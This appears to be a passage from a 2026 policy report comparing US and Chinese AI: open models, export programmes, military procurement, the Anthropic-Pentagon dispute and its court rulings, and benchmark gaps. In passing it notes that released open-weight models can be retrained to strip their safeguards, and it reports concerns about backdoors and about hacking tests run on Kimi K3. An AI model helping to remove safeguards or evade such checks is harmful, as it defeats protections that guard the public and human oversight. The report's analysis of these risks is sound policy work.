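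Beijing now has its own reasons to favour open models. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on secret data, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, also point to prestige and the chance to undercut American labs' revenue. Officials could stop the releases, so allowing them is a policy choice, but companies had already found the strategy profitable before officials approved it.

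### The two loops

Luong argues that open models give China an advantage through two loops, one digital and one physical. The digital loop begins when a lab publishes a model. Developers adapt it for their own tasks and often share the results, which other labs can study and improve. The better models then attract more developers. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Qwen to reason like its own R1 model. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to describe videos, and in late 2025 the adapted version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By then, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models based on Qwen.

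The physical loop begins when a manufacturer further trains a small open model on images from its production line so that it can spot defects. The factory's cameras and machines record new data as the model works. Engineers use this data to improve the model, which can then do harder jobs and produce more data. According to People's Daily Online, the display-panel maker BOE built a model for its factories using Chinese open models and its own production data.

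Small models connect the digital and physical loops. Developers in the digital loop produce many of them, and factories can run them without the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American export controls may slow the training of frontier models but have little effect on the physical loop.

The evidence is much better for the digital loop than for the physical one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, counted 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025. The American total grew only threefold but was still higher in 2025, at 622. For the physical loop, Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saved a little over a million yuan ($140,000) a year. These gains are useful to the factory but far from a national advantage.

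The physical loop also has a gap, because a model's developer receives no data when a factory runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. The factory can improve that copy, but the next Qwen will benefit only if the factory shares its data, and few manufacturers want competitors to learn from their production lines. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, complained in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has tried to encourage sharing by setting up a national data agency and letting companies count data as an asset in their accounts. Until companies share much more, China has many small loops inside separate companies, and an American manufacturer could build one too.

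### Did American controls push China towards openness?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, first released in June, looked for a link between American policy and Chinese use of open software. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to count "forks", the copies developers make of other people's projects. They compared forks of language-model projects with forks of other projects in the weeks around the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022 and around the announcements of chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

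After these events, weekly forks of the average language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. Jin and colleagues also found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers' output on running models with less computing power increased relative to that of American researchers. They consider both results consistent with a move towards technology that no foreign government can cut off, but claim only an association.

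Jin and colleagues' method for telling the two countries apart is weak. They used the hour of day as a stand-in for country, counting activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records normally use universal time, and on that clock Europe's working day and New York's morning would both count as Chinese.

The rule also assigns 18 hours of each day to the Chinese group and six to the American group. A worldwide rise in copying, spread evenly over the day, would therefore look three times as large in China. The measured difference was about twelvefold, so the uneven hours alone do not explain it.

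The open image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek published V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Either release could have caused a burst of copying unrelated to US policy. The result on research also has a problem, because Jin and colleagues compared numbers of papers, and China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly anyway.

Jin and colleagues also found that American researchers mention Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do, while American patents hardly mention them. They suspect that companies' lawyers prefer not to name Chinese models. Publication delays may explain some of the difference, since patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months and R1 appeared in January 2025.

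The study supports the conclusion that Chinese interest in open models probably grew as the controls tightened. Chan thinks the chip shortage made openness more attractive to Chinese labs but does not fully explain it. His view fits the evidence better than a claim that Washington created the Chinese open ecosystem.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

This copying and adapting matters for national power if Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is right. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains more power from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy than from inventing it first. The gains take decades because thousands of ordinary companies have to change how they work. The country that trains many competent engineers usually benefits most, even if another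 has the most brilliant scientists.

Ding's cases include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies later used computers across more of the economy. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than its record of invention suggests.

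If he is right, the nationality of a model matters less than what companies do with it. Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers because it is cheap and good enough, and any gain in productivity goes to an American company. The argument is weaker if AI ends up doing most AI research, since countries that only adopt the technology might never catch up. It also applies less to military power, where a short lead can be decisive.

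Figures on AI use do not yet show a clear leader. Microsoft estimated that 28.3 per cent of people in the United States and 16.3 per cent in China used AI in the second half of 2025, but Luong notes that it had weaker data for China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a Chinese government body, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. The two organisations use different methods, so the Chinese survey figure is not directly comparable with Microsoft's figure for the United States.

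More recent Chinese figures measure activity. By November 2026, China was using more than 500 trillion tokens a day, according to People's Daily Online. That is about 350,000 per person, far more than anyone could read, so software agents and other automated services must account for most of them. High token use doesn't necessarily mean the models are useful, because a badly designed agent can use many tokens and achieve nothing. Beijing's AI Plus targets are no better a guide, since officials have not said how they will measure them.

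China has a clearer lead in factories. Its companies installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American companies installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is much smaller. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but they give Chinese companies more places to try AI, along with engineers who know how to keep automated equipment running.

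By Ding's standard, the United States may be ahead in using AI in offices, while China is better placed to use it in factories. His argument is about productivity across the whole economy, and neither country has shown that AI has raised it.

### How far Chinese models have spread abroad

Chinese open models are popular with developers around the world, but American products had far more ordinary users in 2025.

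| Measure | Leader | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads from Hugging Face, August 2025 | China | How many people use each download |
| Tokens used through OpenRouter, 9–15 November 2026 | China | Customers who buy directly from a lab |
| Visits to language-model websites, August 2025 | United States, with 93 per cent | Apps and downloaded models |

China's industry ministry says Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Labs also earn nothing directly from downloads.

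OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between many companies' models through one service, so it probably attracts people who care about price. Developers used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models through OpenRouter in that November week, or about 17 trillion a day. That is a lot for one service, but only about 3 per cent of daily token use in China.

Price explains much of this popularity. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of tests at about a quarter of the price, according to Luong. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* adds that users can adapt these models to their own needs and data. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen in late 2025.

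### Packages from Washington and Beijing

Washington wants foreign governments to buy American AI as a complete system. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to promote packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The department says the aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

The department invited groups of companies to apply in April 2026 and received 78 applications by the end of June. In November it chose 33 groups, one of them led by the software company Salesforce, for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a menu, and officials will review the groups' export licences faster and refer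 them to federal lenders. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete system.

The programme offers real help, but much of it is introductions and quicker paperwork. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that officials might simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme will change little unless it reaches countries that American companies would otherwise ignore, and those countries usually need cheap loans more than a list of options.

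China promotes its AI abroad through both companies and diplomacy. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The organization promises to help developing countries with AI. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Zhipu sells "sovereign AI agents" to governments. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

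Sharma compares this with the way Huawei and ZTE built telephone networks. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split a new contract between ZTE and Huawei. Leaving such a supplier is also expensive. The US Congress provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the approved costs later reached $4.98 billion.

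A model is easier to replace than a network. A ministry that has downloaded Qwen can keep it indefinitely or switch to an American model within months. Sharma accepts this, but argues that dependence can grow as a country adds Chinese chips and cloud services and trains engineers to use them. Malaysia announced such a combination in 2025, with DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which showed that Washington also has power over countries trying to choose their own AI.

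### After the June shutdown

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, foreign customers learned that they could lose access to American AI overnight. Other governments had the same reason as Canada's to want a second option. RANE warned the same month that American limits on releases could help Chinese companies win foreign sales.

Sales figures do not show customers leaving American models in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, although that total does not show how many foreign customers left or stayed away. By mid-November, Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for 29 weeks, so their lead began in late April, well before the shutdown. The rush to Kimi K3 in July came after the shutdown, but the release of a strong model at a low price is enough to explain it. Governments take years to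 plan and buy large systems, so any loss of trust may appear in their contracts later.

The supply of Chinese models is not fully secure either. Cheung and Wang report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The United States may restrict Chinese models too. In July, American officials were considering trade sanctions on Chinese labs, and more than 230 technology companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

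But a cut-off would affect users of closed and open models differently. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 at once. If Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing new models, foreign users would keep K3 and lose only its successors. This gives a government that fears being cut off a strong reason to keep a copy of an open model, even if it uses an American one every day.

### What happens when a released model proves dangerous

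That permanence is also the main safety problem. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the lab can correct it for everyone or switch the model off. After a lab publishes a model's weights, it can only release a safer version and hope people use it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, adds that others can retrain a released model to remove its safeguards.

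Openness also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can test a model without the developer's permission, study its internal workings and check whether a claimed safeguard survives an attack. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that this kind of scrutiny made open software more reliable and more trusted. The comparison with software is limited, because nobody can yet read a model's weights line by line and correct a mistake, as a programmer can with code. Without the training data, outsiders could also miss a hidden weakness for a long time.

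Tests by the US standards agency found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Luong also warns that Chinese models may censor political topics. An organisation that runs such a model on its own servers protects its data but still gets any censorship built into the model.

Beijing has its own reasons for tolerating the risk. Webster argues that officials do not fear dissidents using open models, because they already watch the platforms where people would have to organise. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. This provides some protection today, but it will not last, because developers can use a large model to train a much smaller one, as DeepSeek did with R1, and criminals can rent or steal computing power.

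Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so testing is most useful before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter checks for more capable models, and Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let labs publish basic models after registering them, require security reviews for frontier models, and keep models that affect national security mostly closed. Huang Li would ban the release of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

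None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, so both governments still mainly checked models that a company runs as a service and could withdraw.

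## Military demand and the private labs

The armed forces of both countries buy AI from private companies, but mostly from different kinds of company. As far as public records show, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys mainly from state defence groups, universities and small technology vendors. It can also download open models without dealing with the labs that made them. The Pentagon has signed contracts directly with leading American labs. In 2026 it tried to cut off one of them, Anthropic, because the company would not drop two limits on the use of its model.

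### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies and universities to strengthen the PLA. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defence agenda. Beijing now wants technology to flow mainly from the civilian economy to the PLA. Officials have also opened more military contracts to private bidders, partly to make state arms makers compete. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for reasons that are unclear.

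McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and classified the 338 that won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Reported value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
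| Newer vendors with no declared state owner | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State-owned enterprises won about 63 per cent of the reported value, while the newer vendors won the most contracts. The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on their average contract value. China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of radar and other military electronics, won 90 contracts. Seven universities with long-standing military ties won 114 in total. Civilian universities also won contracts, including Tsinghua, one of China's best, which won seven. One of these was for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

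McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own reports of their ownership, so not all of the newer vendors are strictly private. Sichuan Tengden, for example, received large investments from two provincial-level governments. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. The vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, won 20 for work such as speech processing and translation. It has close ties to the national champion iFlytek.

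An earlier study by CSET, where McFaul and colleagues work, found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment in 2020 were private companies founded after 2010, so the pattern is not new. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the fusion policy caused it.

Their data also leave out every classified contract. The notices that list a value total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. State groups still face little competition for major weapons. The notices are better evidence of who can enter the market than of who builds the PLA's most important systems.

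The army's requests are more ambitious than these sums suggest. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises another CSET analysis, which found requests for drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems that pick out targets on land, at sea and in space.

Frontier labs may play little direct part in this work. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, examined hundreds of military tenders that mention DeepSeek and found that private companies won most of the contracts to build its models into other systems. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so these companies did not need its help or permission.

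### What the Pentagon buys

American labs once kept more distance from the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. Google let the contract lapse and suffered no official penalty. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and a year later Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each.

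Defence-technology companies turn much of this AI into military systems. Anduril makes drones and the software that controls them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. Staff can then check a target, match it with an available weapon and send the proposed strike to a commander. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

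Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to buy far more drones. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs approval from Congress, but the officials wrote that without that approval Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own branch of the command.

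Hegseth also started a 120-day study of future warfare and put Elon Musk, Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich in charge of it. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) relays a report in The Intercept in which former defence officials warn that both projects invite waste and fraud. Musk's and Luckey's companies already sell to the Pentagon, so the heads of two suppliers are helping to decide what it will need.

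### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

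In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent the surveillance Anthropic feared.

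The Pentagon grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

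On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

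Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the main memorandum against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, although government lawyers later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

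### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, a day after Trump's order. The Pentagon could still use Claude during the phase-out period, and Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

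AI has not been shown to have caused that strike. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the intelligence was out of date, Maven could have displayed it correctly and still led people to the wrong target.

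According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see how the military used its model. Human approval is a weak safeguard if officers have to review hundreds of targets in a day, though no public record shows how long they spent on each one.

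### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Later that month, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and in August she ruled for Anthropic. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining claim was that they could not trust Anthropic, and they based it largely on the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She also found that Hegseth had no power to order a boycott, although the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

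On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The court applied a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work as the buyer needs. The majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training, and reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions because it could not rely on models "trapped in amber". It also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

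The majority is right that an army using a closed model depends on what the company does in its next training run, but this is also true of closed models from OpenAI and Google. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but so is every frontier model. The Pentagon could therefore use the majority's reasoning against almost any lab that refused its terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

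Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

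The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin ruled against Hegseth's wider boycott and the ban on use by other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. They had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree to the rehearing.

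### What a company can refuse

An American lab can refuse a military contract, but the Anthropic case shows that it can lose much more than the contract is worth. The company's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, about 1 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told Lin's court that Hegseth's boycott could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Private money gave the company some protection, as Musacchio and Lazzarini's account of state capitalism would suggest. But the Pentagon, though a small customer, could still harm it through its legal powers and its influence over other contractors.

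Anthropic could also ask the courts to suspend the boycott, and the government still wanted its product. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency had begun using the company's Mythos model, although that did not spare Anthropic from the export-control order in June. A small company that gets most of its income from the Pentagon would find it much harder to hold out. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's terms and risking the label. That could discourage labs from telling the military when a model is not safe for a particular use.

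Very little is known about Chinese labs refusing military work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and the state can requisition civilian resources when it mobilises for war. Neither obliges a lab to bid for an ordinary PLA contract. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that did bid, and winners can gain subsidies and a better reputation, so the PLA may seldom need to force anyone.

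A Chinese lab that objected to military work could choose not to bid, which would leave no public record. It would have good reason to keep quiet, since it depends on officials to register its chatbots. Some Chinese companies do set limits in public. Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, signed a pledge in 2022 not to add weapons to its general-purpose robots. The PLA has since shown armed robot dogs that look much like Unitree's, and the company has said it does not sell to the military.

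Labs that publish their models' weights lose most of their power to refuse military use, wherever they are based. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military question-answering tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited this.

### Why military use hardens the rivalry

The same chip can train a chatbot, run a war game or sort satellite images, so an exporter cannot tell from the chip how it will be used. Washington could blacklist the PLA's suppliers one by one, but McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the newer vendors and research institutions faced no American sanctions. New suppliers also appear often. Limits on chip sales to all of China are easier to enforce, but they also hurt labs that do no military work.

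Suspicion has also reduced contact between researchers. The University of California, Berkeley, ended a partnership with Tsinghua University after a congressional committee reported on Tsinghua's defence ties in 2024. Such partnerships can help China's military, but they also give outsiders some idea of what Chinese researchers are working on.

Secrecy makes each side likely to assume the worst. In January 2025 the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military. Reuters could not verify the procurement data behind the claim. Mentions of DeepSeek in tenders cannot prove that the company helped willingly, because the army could have downloaded the model without its help.

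American events can look equally alarming to a Chinese planner. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, punished Anthropic, which had ruled out autonomous weapons, and then announced a command for autonomous warfare. The planner may give little weight to Anthropic's win in one court, or to the fact that Congress has yet to approve the command. American analysts can likewise overlook how small most of the PLA's public AI contracts are.

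Both governments also fear hidden controls in technology they did not build. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Michael's memorandum raised the same concern about Claude. The Pentagon could not resolve this concern with Anthropic, an American company whose model it had already tested. China and the United States would find it much harder to reassure each other about military systems that neither will let the other inspect. Their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons does not cover systems that choose targets for conventional weapons.

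## Where each country is ahead, by measure

American companies have the best AI models and by far the most computing power, while China has more electricity and more factory robots. Dan Wang, who studies China at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Both figures are fairly consistent with primary data, but the lead in months depends heavily on the test used to measure it.

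### The best models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single score for each model. Using a method from exam research, Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. A model therefore gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

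On this index, the leading model was American at every point from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses a similar method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it only two months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI belongs to a government that restricts Chinese AI, so its result deserves some suspicion. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

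OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model that CAISI compared with V4. V4 came close to it on familiar tests but fell far behind on new ones. On a mathematics competition, V4 scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

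News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). It fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap as almost completely closed and gives the widely quoted figure of 2.7 per cent.

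That 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The percentage is misleading because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how good the models are. The 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is close, but voters mostly ask everyday questions, which many models answer well.

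The United States also leads in counts of new models, though by less than before. In 2023 it released 61 leading models and China released 15, according to Fudan University. The latest count is 50 for the United States and 30 for China (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026)). These counts do not measure how good each model is.

### Calculating a lead in months

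Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it. Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 160. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 4.5-point gap between the two models is equivalent to about four months of progress.

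1. The two models are 4.5 points apart.
2. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about 3.8 months to rise by 4.5 points. American models had therefore probably reached K3's level by mid-February.
3. K3 came out 1.2 months after Fable 5, so the lead is 3.8 plus 1.2, or about five months.

scaling01 got a similar answer without using the trend. The American models that scored just below and just above K3 were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier.

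This estimate is imprecise. K3's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 153.9 to 158.2, and that uncertainty alone means the lead could be anywhere from a little under three months to six and a half. The estimate also relies on an average rate of improvement of 14 points a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by eight points since January. At the average rate, that gap would equal almost seven months, but the measured delay was four because the leading models had been improving faster.

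Changing the benchmark changes the result even more. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, between Claude Opus 4.8 (56) and Fable 5 (60). When K3 appeared, Opus 4.8 was 1.6 months old and Fable 5 was 1.2 months old. scaling01 points out that coding and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of this index, and K3 is especially good at them. K3 beat every American model at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

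K3 did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers tried it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never gained full control of the software, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

| Chinese model | Test | Months behind |
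|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The cyber figure for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

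Release dates also leave out models that labs have but haven't yet released. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. Counting from that model and date, the lead over K3 grows from five months to more than nine. This overstates the American lead, because Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before announcing it. Nobody outside the labs knows how long each one held its model back.

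Distillation makes the lead harder to interpret, because a short gap may partly reflect how fast a lab can copy. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of large-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness at hacking as support for the allegations. That would make sense if American labs' safeguards blocked the most useful hacking answers, so that they couldn't be copied.

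There is evidence against giving distillation too much credit. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend, and argues that distillation is clearly part of the explanation but far from all of it. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says Chinese labs have found ways for a model to work out which parts of a long text matter using much less computation.

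The lead can also be measured forwards, as the time China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. If Chinese labs lost access to distillation, this forward gap would probably grow, though the backward gap would stay the same at first.

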